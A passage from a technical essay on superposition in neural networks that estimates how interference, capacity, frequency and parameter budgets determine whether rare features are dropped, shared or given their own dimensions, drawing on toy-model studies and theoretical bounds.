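A negative bias suppresses weak interference because any reading too small to overcome the bias becomes zero. The error added by storing a rare feature then depends on how often interference alone is large enough to overcome the bias.

A short estimate shows how wide the layer has to be. It assumes that $k$ other features are active, each at strength 1, that all the directions are random and independent with length 1, and that the interference follows a normal distribution. The overlap of two random directions averages zero and has a variance of $1/d$, so the interference from $k$ active features has a variance of $k/d$. If the threshold is ½, halfway between the correct readings for an absent feature and a present one, the chance of a false alarm on any token is at most

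$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1/2)^2}{2k/d}\right)=e^{-d/8k}$$

The feature is truly present on a share $p$ of tokens. For a reading above the threshold to be more often right than wrong, false alarms must be rarer than that, which requires roughly

$$d>8k\,\ln\frac1p$$

The widths for different features are:

| Feature | Frequency | Width if 20 are active | Width if 100 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.04 | 520 | 2,600 |
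| Neighbourhood | 10⁻⁶ | 2,200 | 11,100 |
| Coffee shop | 10⁻⁸ | 2,900 | 14,700 |
| One token in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 3,300 | 16,600 |

The coffee shop feature is four million times rarer than the French feature but needs less than six times the width, because the required width grows only with the logarithm of rarity. A layer wide enough for one-in-a-million features would need to be only 50% wider for one-in-a-billion features. The required width also grows in direct proportion to the number of features active at once, so doubling that number doubles the width.

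The estimate is very sensitive to $k$ when the width is fixed. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 20 active features produce interference of about 0.09. If the interference is normally distributed, a reading falsely crosses the threshold on about four tokens in a hundred million. That is one false alarm for every 25 mentions of the neighbourhood, and four for every mention of the coffee shop. With 100 active features, false alarms occur on 0.8 per cent of tokens. The reading for French would still be useful, but the coffee shop would have about 800,000 false alarms for every true one. We don't know which value of $k$ is more accurate, because the figure of 100 for Gemma counts latents rather than features.

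The coffee shop feature's rarity does not make the interference stronger, but the same amount of noise makes its reading less reliable than the French feature's, because false alarms can occur on many more tokens. A probe for the coffee shop could therefore fire mostly on unrelated text even if the network stores the feature as well as any other.

A network could also compensate for this by treating rare features differently. It could raise the threshold. With 20 active features and a threshold of 0.8 instead of ½, the coffee shop feature needs a width of only about 1,150, but the reading misses about 6 per cent of true mentions. The network could also give the feature a longer direction to strengthen its signal. At a given width, a direction 2.4 times as long would make the coffee shop reading as reliable as the one for French. The longer direction would interfere more with other features,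 but only on the one token in a hundred million that mentions the shop.

### A typical set of features and every possible set

A theorem of the same form appears in Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. It applies to any fixed set of $k$ active features whose strengths are at most 1, in a layer with random directions. Without other noise, projection reads all $m$ features to within an error of $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

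$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

An error limit of ½ gives a width of $8k\ln(2m/\delta)$, which is the threshold estimate with $2m/\delta$ in place of $1/p$. For 20 active features out of a million and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the width is about 3,060. If all the features are equally frequent, each has a frequency of $p = k/m$, so the threshold estimate also depends on the number of features and becomes $8k\ln(m/k)$.

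Vompa also tested the normal approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features. The approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were infrequent, but the 40,000 trials run for each setting can measure failure rates only down to about 0.25 per cent. The coffee shop figures assume that the approximation still holds at a failure rate of one in a hundred million.

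These results apply to a typical set of active features, in which positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. A readout that has to work for every possible set needs far more width. Suppose $k$ features each have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the probe, where $d$ is the width. If the signs are random, the overlaps add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$, but if all the signs agree, they add up to about $k/\sqrt d$. Keeping $k/\sqrt d$ below a fixed limit requires a width proportional to $k^2$.

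This is why the width that Garg and colleagues found to be enough for linear probes has a factor of $k^2$. They also prove that a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary, so no choice of directions and probes can do much better. The proof shows that in a narrower layer, some probe overlaps with at least $2k$ other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of those overlaps must have the same sign, so when those $k$ features are active together, the interference exceeds $\varepsilon$. For 20 active features out of a million, an error limit of ½ and a 1 per cent chance that the random directions fail, their construction uses about 103,000 dimensions, more than 30 times the width from Vompa's theorem. The constants in such proofs are generous, but they don't account for the difference between $k$ and $k^2$.

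A bias and a ReLU do not remove this limit, because they never reverse the order of two readings. If some set of $k$ other features raises the reading higher than the feature itself does, no threshold can separate the two cases, with or without them. The ReLU helped the antipodal pair by reducing the average error, but one combination of features still could not be read.

Log-loss is also an average, so the typical case is probably the better guide to how much sharing training would allow. A set of features that almost never occurs together can produce a badly wrong reading while adding very little to the training loss. The worst-case result still matters to anyone who needs accurate readings for unusual combinations of features.

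Linear probes can also work when the feature directions overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the directions are almost parallel, all the probes are almost parallel, and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet every feature can be read accurately. This works only if the probes and directions are long enough to make up for the small cosine of the angle between them. If no probe or direction is much longer than 1, each probe has to point nearly the same way as its feature's direction.

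### Reading all the features jointly

Thresholding treats each feature separately. Estimating all the features together can be more accurate, because an active French feature also explains the small reading it causes for the coffee shop feature. Sparse optimisation does this by choosing, among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations $h$, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

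*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) gives conditions under which this procedure finds the true values exactly. The main requirement is that any weighted sum of a sufficiently small set of feature directions has nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions meet it with overwhelming probability when the width is of order $k\log(m/k)$. This is proportional to $k$, as in the typical case for a threshold, but the guarantee covers every set of $k$ features.

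Conditions based only on pairwise overlaps are much more restrictive. One earlier condition, which Candes and colleagues cite, guarantees stable recovery of at most $(1/\mu+1)/4$ active features, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap. For Gemma's width, $\mu$ is at least about 1/48, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active features.

The procedure also tolerates imperfect data. If the activations are noisy, the error in the recovered values is at most a constant times the size of the noise. The constant is about 9 or 10 under the conditions for which Candes and colleagues calculated it. If more than $k$ features are active but the extra ones are weak, they add an error proportional to the sum of their strengths divided by $\sqrt k$, so many weak features can add as much error as a few strong ones.

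These guarantees apply when the feature directions are already known and an optimisation problem is solved for every token. A single network layer cannot solve such a problem, because it computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each. Several layers in succession could solve it approximately, and Vompa cites proofs that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can do this. If trained models do, they could pack features more densely than any one-step readout could recover. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

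### From squared error to log-loss

The toy model minimises squared error with fixed importances, whereas a language model minimises log-loss. The two are linked through the logits, which are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the probabilities would have been exactly right, but interference raises the logit of one token, with true probability $q$, by an amount $t$. The divergence from the true probabilities is then

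$$\ln(1-q+qe^t)-qt\;\approx\;q\,(e^t-1-t)$$

The approximation holds as long as $qe^t$ is small. When $t$ is also small, the result is about $qt^2/2$, so log-loss acts like a squared error for small disturbances, with importance proportional to the token's probability. A false rise of 1 adds 0.12 nats to the loss for a token with probability ½, but only 0.0000007 nats for a token with probability one in a million.

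Suppose a rare feature fires on one token in a million and raises a particular token's probability from one in a million to ½, which takes a rise of 13.8 in the logit. Suppose also that the model reads the feature by projection without a threshold, and that 20 other features are active in 2,304 dimensions. Interference of 0.09 in the reading then becomes noise of about 1.3 in the logit. If the noise is normally distributed, it increases the loss by an average of $1.3\times10^{-6}$ nats per token. The feature reduces the loss by 6.2 nats each time it is present, or $6.2\times10^{-6}$ nats per token, so storing it reduces the loss overall. Under the squared-error rule above, the feature would have to fire on 0.4 per cent of tokens to be worth storing.

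With 100 active features instead of 20, the added loss rises to $6\times10^{-5}$ nats, about ten times the reduction in loss from storing the feature. It rises so steeply because it grows exponentially with $t$ when the noise is large. In that case, the network would need a threshold or another way to filter the reading.

Noise adds little to the loss in this example because the token is rare, not because the feature is. If an equally rare feature raises a token's probability from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, the logit has to rise by 2.9, and with 20 active features the noise is 0.27. But the false rises affect a token that often comes next, so they increase the loss by about 0.0018 nats per token, roughly two thousand times as much as the feature reduces it. A feature for a coffee shop that helps predict the shop's unusual name is therefore much easier to store than one that changes the probability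 of a common word.

Noise on individual tokens can also add up, even when each token's noise adds little to the loss. If every logit in the vocabulary has independent noise with variance $s^2$, and no single token is very likely, the loss rises by about $s^2/2$ nats in total. With $s = 0.1$ that is 0.005 nats, hundreds of times the most that recognising the neighbourhood could reduce the loss.

All these estimates assume that interference reaches the logits directly. In a real model, noise in the middle layers passes through later layers, which may filter it out or amplify it. But if the estimates are roughly right, log-loss penalizes noise only slightly in features that affect only improbable tokens. Many rare features may be like this, but a rare feature that affects common tokens would need a cleaner readout to be worth storing.

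## Dropped, shared or given its own dimension: how frequency decides

A network of fixed width has limited space for its features, so storing one well leaves less room for the others. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature: the network drops it, stores it in space shared with other features, or gives it its own dimension. Rarity affects the outcome because a rare feature seldom interferes with the others, but storing it also reduces the loss very little.

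### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both together from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, like the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam.

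The network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both as an antipodal pair. Write $p$ for the frequency of both features. By the costs calculated earlier for a pair without a bias, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss when

$$\frac{p}{2-p}<\frac{I_2}{I_1}<\frac{2-p}{p}$$

Below the lower limit the best network drops the second feature, and above the upper limit it drops the first. If both features are always active, sharing never beats dropping one of them. At a frequency of ½, sharing is better when the importances are within a factor of 3 of each other, and at 0.01 the factor is 199. Elhage and colleagues found sharp borders between the regions, both in their calculation and in the trained networks. At a border, two quite different arrangements have the same loss, and the best one changes abruptly.

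This diagram always gives both features the same frequency, so it does not show what happens when one feature is rarer than the rest. Suppose a model has two dimensions for three equally important, independent features. The loss from an antipodal pair is proportional to the product of the two features' frequencies, so the pairing with the lowest loss puts the two rarest features together and gives the most common one its own dimension. French would have its own dimension, and the San Francisco neighbourhood might share one with a coffee shop in another city. However rare the coffee shop is, dropping it would add more loss than having it share a dimension.

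Antipodal pairs hold only two features per dimension, though. Any further feature must have a positive overlap with at least one of the others.

### One rare feature among four common ones

Elhage and colleagues tested this with five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature fired on 5 per cent of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. They then changed the frequency of only one feature. The other directions moved away from it when it fired more often and towards it when it fired less often. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs made up of the four common features, and the network dropped the rare one.

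We can estimate where the collapse happens by considering only inputs with one active feature. In a regular pentagon with the best bias and lengths, the mean squared error is about 0.016 each time any of the five features is active. Two antipodal pairs cause no error when one of their four features is active, but an error of 0.33 each time the fifth is. If the common features have frequency $p_0$ and the rare one has frequency $p$, dropping it is better when

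$$0.33\,p<0.016\,(4p_0+p)$$

So the network should drop a feature that fires less than about a fifth as often as its neighbours. This estimate leaves out the stretching of the pentagon, which favours keeping the feature, and inputs with several active features, which favour dropping it.

In a pentagon, unlike in an antipodal pair, the rare feature's own frequency matters because some of the overlaps are positive. Rarity reduces the loss from storing the feature, but it can reduce the benefit even faster. As the feature becomes rarer, the benefit shrinks towards zero, but the loss from false readings, or from the bias that suppresses them, does not.

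A factor of five is far smaller than the factor of four million between French and the coffee shop. But in the experiment, the rare feature had only common neighbours, whereas a language model has many other rare features that could share space with it. Elhage and colleagues also had trouble training these two-dimensional networks, so they fitted each one several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The pentagon and its collapse therefore show which arrangement is best, but a single training run might not find it.

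### Feature capacity

In the pentagon, each feature has a fraction of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity and define it as

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds its overlaps with the others. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and 0 for a feature that the network does not store. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality.

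The formula gives each feature in an antipodal pair a capacity of $1/(1+1)=\tfrac12$. It gives $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$ for each of three directions 120 degrees apart, and ⅖ for each feature in a regular pentagon. In each of these arrangements, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions used, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed the width $d$. When the pentagon collapses, the rare feature loses its ⅖ of a dimension and each of the other four gains a tenth.

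Equally frequent and equally important features can still end up with different capacities. When Elhage and colleagues stored 400 such features in 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at a few values, including ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and 0, each corresponding to a particular geometric arrangement. A feature with low capacity is therefore not necessarily rare.

### Sharing out a fixed capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a budget. The network minimises its loss $L$, which depends on all the capacities, subject to two limits:

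$$0\le C_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_i C_i\le d$$

The marginal benefit of capacity for a feature is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature's capacity $C_i$ grows. If two features share space and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features that share space must have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets its own dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least that high when its capacity reaches 1. The network drops a feature if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero capacity. These rules hold under the assumptions that extra capacity never increases the loss and that each permitted allocation corresponds to some set of directions.

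Sharing also requires diminishing returns to capacity. If each additional unit of capacity were worth more than the last, the network could always gain by moving capacity from one feature to another, until every feature had either a whole dimension or nothing.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model exactly. Its task is to compute a single number, $y=\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where the $x_i$ are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 and $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has fewer neurons than there are features, and each neuron squares its input. The expected loss is

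$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\bigl(\lVert W_i\rVert^2-v_i\bigr)^2+2\sum_{i\ne j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the fourth moment, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum is the error in each feature's contribution, and the second is interference. Sparsity gives the first sum more weight, so the network tolerates more overlap.

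The best network gives a feature its own dimension if $v_i>\lambda$, drops it if $v_i<2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$, and lets it share dimensions if $v_i$ is in between. The value of $\lambda$ is the one that makes the capacities add up to $d$. If the fourth moment $\kappa$ is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or none. A normally distributed feature has $\kappa$ of exactly 3. A feature that is zero except on a fraction $p$ of inputs, where it takes one of two opposite values, has $\kappa=1/p$, so such features can share only if they are active on less than a third of inputs. At $p=0.01$, features share dimensions over a range of importance of almost 50 to 1.

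A very important feature keeps its own dimension even when sparsity is extreme. For example, with six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others has its own dimension at any value of $\kappa$.

Scherlis and colleagues gave all features the same distribution, but their derivation also works for unequal frequencies. Suppose that every feature takes one of two opposite values when active and has the same effect on the output each time. Rescaling the features to equal variance makes $v_i$ proportional to $p_i$, while the fourth moment becomes $1/p_i$. For rare features, the two changes cancel in the condition for dropping a feature. The best network then drops none of them, and with $k$ features active on average, the capacities are roughly

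$$C_i\approx\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{p_i\,d}{k}\right)$$

With 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions, a feature gets its own dimension if it fires on more than about 0.9 per cent of tokens, as the French feature does. The neighbourhood feature gets about one ten-thousandth of a dimension, and the coffee shop feature gets about a millionth.

In this solution, all features that share dimensions have equally strong directions and the same interference, with a variance of about $k/d$, so the rare ones have readings no noisier than the rest despite their tiny capacities. Scherlis and colleagues point out that capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature and its projection reading. The coffee shop feature has a low capacity because the shop itself so seldom changes its reading. Capacity measured this way is therefore lower for rarer features even when every feature is stored equally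 well.

Rarity is never a reason to drop a feature in the quadratic model, but it was in the pentagon network, because their outputs differ. The quadratic model adds everything into one number, and two overlapping features cause an error only when both are active. The pentagon network has a separate output for every feature, so its error also includes false readings of absent features. Whether a language model should drop a feature because it is rare depends on which of the two its later layers resemble more closely.

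Capacity can change smoothly or in jumps. Scherlis and colleagues show that when a network uses its whole capacity, the features fall into blocks that do not interfere with one another, and the capacities in each block add up to a whole number. The pentagon is a block of five features sharing two dimensions. Capacity can't move from it to another block in small amounts, so the pentagon has to change shape abruptly. Their quadratic model always forms a single large block, in which a feature's capacity can shrink gradually as its importance falls.

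### Power-law frequencies and weight decay

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when thousands of features with very unequal frequencies compete for dimensions. They used the storing-and-restoring network described earlier, without importance weights. Feature $i$ was active with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and when active it took a random value between 0 and 2. In most experiments, $p_i$ was proportional to $1/i^{a}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank, and an average of one feature was active per input. The smaller networks had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and the larger ones had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

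They also controlled how many features a network stored by changing weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With positive weight decay, the directions of frequent features had lengths near 1 and the rest had lengths near 0. The network stored about as many features as there were dimensions, which is called weak superposition. They implemented negative weight decay as a pull towards length 1, so each step lengthened directions shorter than 1 and shortened longer ones. The network then stored all its features, which is called strong superposition.

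In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network dropped. An active feature has an average squared value of 4/3, so the loss is about 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features. If the network keeps the $d$ most frequent ones and $a$ is greater than 1, this gives

$$L\;\approx\;\frac43\sum_{i>d}p_i\;\propto\; d^{-(a-1)}$$

The trained networks closely matched this formula. When the frequencies followed some other curve, the loss in weak superposition did not follow a power law.

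In strong superposition, no feature is missing and the loss comes from overlaps. Typical squared overlaps are about $1/d$, so the loss should fall in proportion to $1/d$ regardless of the frequencies. In the larger networks, the measured exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law with $a=1.2$, and 0.89 for a linear decline. For steeper power laws the loss fell faster, and Liu and colleagues summarised the results with the rule that the exponent is about $\max\{1,\,2(a-1)\}$. The effect of doubling the width therefore differs greatly between the two regimes:

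| Frequency exponent $a$ | Loss exponent, weak | Reduction from doubling width | Loss exponent, strong | Reduction from doubling width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 75% |

At the same width, networks in strong superposition also had a lower loss.

Strong superposition stores every feature, but not equally well. The feature directions formed two groups by length. The most frequent features had lengths above 1, and their squared overlaps with one another were close to the theoretical minimum of about $1/d$. The number of features in this group grew roughly as $d^2/2$, much faster than the width $d$, until the group included every feature. The less frequent features had lengths slightly below 1 and larger overlaps. Some of their average squared overlaps were near 1 and hardly fell as the networks became wider.

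The $2(a-1)$ in the rule follows from this division. If features past rank $d^2/2$ are so poorly separated that their loss does not shrink with width, they add loss in proportion to their total frequency, which falls as $d^{-2(a-1)}$. In this worst case, storing them improves on dropping them by at most a constant factor.

A squared overlap near 1 means that two features point in almost the same or almost opposite directions. If the features for two equally rare coffee shops had almost the same direction, every mention of one shop would also produce a reading for the other, and half of each shop's readings would be false. The network would effectively have merged the two features, and its predictions would suffer the loss calculated earlier for merged contexts. It could still tell both shops from French, because in Liu and colleagues' picture the poorly separated features are squeezed into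 a small region, where they overlap mainly with each other. This noise appears when a researcher tries to distinguish one rare feature from another, but hardly at all on ordinary text.

Suppose the $d^2/2$ rule held for a layer as wide as Gemma's. The layer would have room for about 2.7 million well-separated features. If a billion features had frequencies inversely proportional to rank and 20 were active on average, a feature that fires on one token in a million would rank at about 940,000, and one that fires on one token in a hundred million at about 94 million. Only the neighbourhood, not the coffee shop, would then be in the well-separated group. However, the rule comes from far smaller networks, and Liu and colleagues caution that their two groups are a simplification. They suspect that the space given to a feature shrinks continuously as its frequency falls.

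These results are the most direct toy-model evidence for the third step of the argument, that networks store rare structure with more noise. But Liu and colleagues imposed strong superposition through an optimizer setting that pulls every direction towards length 1, which keeps even the rarest feature in the network whether or not storing it reduces the loss. The experiments show how features divide the space when the network has to store all of them, but not whether training would store them without that pressure. Liu and colleagues report that language models represent all their tokens without any such setting, but they did not establish why. They also did not solve their toy model mathematically, so the rule for the exponent is an observation with a partial explanation.

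### From partial to full representation

In a follow-up, *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network without weight decay or growth. Every feature's direction started at length 1, so a final length near zero means training removed that feature.

Guo and colleagues first tested 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks stored some of these features with lengths of around 1 and dropped the rest, whose lengths were near 0. As the width increased, the number of stored features grew continuously until the network stored them all, which Guo and colleagues call a transition from partial to full representation. Even in partial representation, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition does not require a special optimizer setting, but storing every feature requires enough width.

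The transition comes from the same comparison as before, between the cost of storing a feature and the cost of dropping it. A dropped feature adds a loss proportional to its frequency, $k/m$, where $m$ is the number of features, and this loss does not depend on the width. With these feature values, a stored feature in a wide network adds roughly

$$\frac{2}{3}\,\frac{k^2}{m\,d}\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

This grows with the square of the number of active features and falls as the network becomes wider. Each additional stored feature also adds noise to all the others, which doubles the width needed to make storing everything worthwhile. The critical width is then about

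$$d^{*}\approx k\,\ln\frac mk$$

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 265 dimensions, and the trained networks had reached full representation by 350. As the networks became wider, the loss hardly fell until the critical width, then fell in proportion to $1/d$, as in the strong superposition of Liu and colleagues.

The formula has the same form as the threshold estimate in the previous section but gives only an eighth of the width. That estimate required a reading above ½ to be right more often than wrong, whereas here storing the feature only has to lower the network's squared error. A network just above its critical width may therefore store features that nobody could read reliably. With a hundred features active out of a billion equally frequent ones, the critical width would be about 1,600, less than Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

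Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal. More frequent features were more likely to survive in narrow networks, and as the width increased, the network added features roughly from most to least frequent. A steeper decline in frequency raised the critical width, so a network needs more dimensions to store all the features when some are much rarer than others. The steeper decline also lowered the total loss, because the common features, which account for most of the loss, received more space.

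Features divided clearly into stored and dropped only for power-law exponents up to about 1. At an exponent of 2, their lengths varied continuously with rank even in narrow networks, with no clear cutoff for dropped features. Token frequencies in language follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, which is near this limit, so it is hard to tell whether the division applies to language.

In networks that stored every feature, the frequent ones again had more space and less interference. But their directions were shorter than those of rare features, whereas Liu and colleagues found them to be longer. Guo and colleagues attribute the rare features' longer directions to the bias. A rare feature receives more interference, so the network learns a more negative bias for it, which filters out false readings, and a longer direction, which restores the true ones. The pentagon networks also made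 up for a negative bias with longer directions.

Both studies therefore find that rare features overlap more with others, but they disagree on whether the directions of rare features are weaker. Liu and colleagues' optimizer pulled all lengths towards 1, which may have prevented this compensation, though the frequency distributions also differed. In the experiment where Guo and colleagues compared the lengths, the exponent was only 0.2, so the most common of the 10,000 features fired about six times as often as the rarest. Their mathematical explanation assumes even smaller differences in frequency. It predicted the sign of each effect but overestimated the size, so applying it when one feature is millions of times rarer than another would be a guess.

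*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) reports a small experiment in which networks had to store five features of unequal frequency in two dimensions, with eight random starts for each setting. No network stored more than four features, and many stored about three, which fits the collapse of the pentagon. But when all the features were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent ones, not the rarest.

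One commenter suggested that the most frequent features take up the most space, and that the network can use the same space for several rarer ones. Another suggested that if a feature is active on nearly all inputs, the bias can predict its average. Both explanations are plausible. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the network predicts the average of a dropped feature, the loss from dropping it is $p/3-p^2/4$. Dropping a feature that is always active then adds no more loss than dropping one that is active on a third of inputs, but the always-active feature interferes three times as often. This effect disappears at low frequencies, where the loss from dropping a feature is nearly proportional to $p$, so we can infer little from the result about features as rare as neighbourhoods and coffee shops. The result is minor evidence in any case, because it comes from only a few networks and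 the comparison to uniform frequencies did not hold the average frequency fixed.

### What the toy models leave out

All the main results above assume that features are active independently. Guo and colleagues varied how much the number of active features fluctuates from one input to the next, and found that larger fluctuations raise the critical width. But they kept all the features interchangeable, so every pair was equally likely to occur together. In language, many features tend to occur together, such as those for a coffee shop and its neighbourhood.

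These models also leave out hierarchy. A text that mentions the coffee shop is usually also about San Francisco, a business and the shop's neighbourhood. A network could build the shop's direction mostly from those broader features, plus a small component that distinguishes it from similar shops. The overlap between the shop and its neighbourhood would then be useful, because a readout that only partly detects the shop would still detect the right part of the city. The capacity formula nevertheless counts every overlap as a loss of space.

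The largest omission in toy models is prediction. A toy network is given its features and has to reconstruct their values, so every feature it drops adds to its loss. A language model has to compute its features from text, and a missing or noisy feature raises its loss only if it changes the next-token probabilities. The model may therefore drop a fairly common feature that no longer affects the prediction, or give a lot of space to a rare one that changes the prediction completely.

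The toy networks are also trained on far more examples of their rarest features, relative to the length of training, than a real model would be. In the larger power-law networks of Liu and colleagues, the least frequent feature was active on about one input in 300,000, so a standard run of 41 million inputs contained about 130 examples. A feature as rare as the coffee shop would probably not have appeared in such a run.

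## What rare features cost in weights and training examples

A language model has to work features out from text. For each feature, it needs weights that detect the feature, weights that use it to change the prediction, and enough examples to train both. A direction for the coffee shop can cause little interference and still not be worth learning if it requires too many weights or examples.

### Representing features and computing them

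Suppose the coffee shop feature should be active when a text contains the shop's name and is about San Francisco, because other cities have cafés with the same name. The feature is then the logical AND of two others. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how large a network must be to compute many such ANDs when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. A width of order $\log m'$ is enough to represent $m'$ features if few are active at once, but Adler and Shavit prove that computing them takes at least on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits of parameters.

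If the network may make no errors, the proof is a simple count. A task is a list of $m'$ pairs chosen from $m$ input features, and only the weights determine which list the network computes. If two different tasks had identical weights, the network would get at least one of them wrong. The weights must therefore have at least as many possible settings as there are tasks, which gives

$$\text{bits of parameters}\;\ge\;\log_2(\text{number of tasks})\;\approx\;m'\log_2\binom{m}{2}$$

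With a million inputs and a million outputs, there are $5\times10^{11}$ pairs to choose from, so each output takes about 39 bits.

For a network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, this means a width of order $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. By these formulas, going from a million features to a billion increases the width needed to represent them by half, the width needed to compute them nearly 40-fold, and the number of parameter bits 1,500-fold.

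Specifying which two features to combine takes the same number of bits however often they occur together. A rare feature therefore needs about as much space in the weights as a common one of the same kind, but it reduces the log-loss on far fewer tokens.

The bound applies to almost all tasks in a family, but a single task may need far less. If a list of ANDs follows a pattern, a network can store the pattern instead of the list. Coffee shop names follow few patterns, so they are probably closer to the worst case than the rules for forming plurals.

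Some very large tasks are also single tasks. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which one layer makes every pairwise AND of its inputs readable by a linear map. When the inputs are in superposition, the layer's width grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. This is consistent with the bound because computing every pair involves no choice among pairs. A later layer that uses one particular pair still needs weights that select it.

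Hänni and colleagues found that suitable random layers make the AND of every pair of features readable. A researcher could therefore build a probe that detects "this name and San Francisco" in a model that never uses the combination.

The bound also changes if the network may make errors. Adler and Shavit give the example of tasks that differ on only one input. A network that gives the same outputs for every task is wrong on at most that input, and it needs no parameters to tell the tasks apart. With errors allowed, their bound counts only tasks that differ from one another on a large enough share of inputs. Leaving out one rare feature affects the answer on very few inputs, and log-loss tolerates this kind of error. The theorem therefore sets a minimum number of parameters for computing many features, but it does not imply that training will use parameters to compute the rare ones.

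### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a language model can store per parameter. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with random details such as a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. One person's details contain about 48 bits, not counting the name. They used the log-loss on the words that carry the facts to calculate how many bits each model must have stored. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3.

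At 2 bits per parameter, the 39 bits for one AND would take about 20 parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would have room for about 360 million such features if it stored nothing else. That would include the coffee shop, which ranked at about 94 million in the earlier example with a billion features. This comparison is rough because a network may not store computations as compactly as facts.

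When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models also store rare knowledge at this rate. But every fact in that experiment was equally rare, so it shows that short training leaves capacity unused. It didn't test whether a model trained on common and rare facts together stores the rare ones less efficiently.

Another of their experiments did mix frequencies. One eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared at all. The models learned practically nothing about the people in the pool, yet this text greatly slowed learning about the others. The approximate capacities for the useful facts, in bits per parameter, were:

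| Appearances of each useful fact | Useful text only | With seven eighths unlearnable text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | not reported | 0.33 |
| 600 | not reported | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

When the other seven eighths instead repeated facts about only a thousand people, the capacity for the useful facts did not fall. So text about things too rare to learn was the main obstacle to learning a moderately rare fact, rather than competition from common facts. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss of capacity at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models could evidently learn which passages were worth memorizing. A coffee shop that appears mainly in a well-edited city guide may therefore be easier to learn about than one that appears equally often in spam.

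The model's design also mattered more for the rarer facts. The gated layers used in Llama and Mistral models made no difference when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but they reduced capacity by a factor of about 1.3 when each fact appeared 100 times.

Whether a feature is rare by this measure depends on the size of the training run. In a run of ten trillion tokens, the coffee shop feature would be active on 100,000 of them. If one in a hundred of those tokens depended on the shop's address, there would be 1,000 training examples of the address, enough for full capacity. For a feature a thousand times rarer, there would be one.

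Later measurements agree only roughly on the capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-family models on random data, which contain no pattern to generalise from, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78 bits per parameter for a different set of transformers. Given this range, the 360 million features above could as easily be 140 million or 650 million. Because random data have no common or rare facts, these tests measure total capacity but not how a model divides it between the two.

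According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Computing half the functions, or all of them roughly

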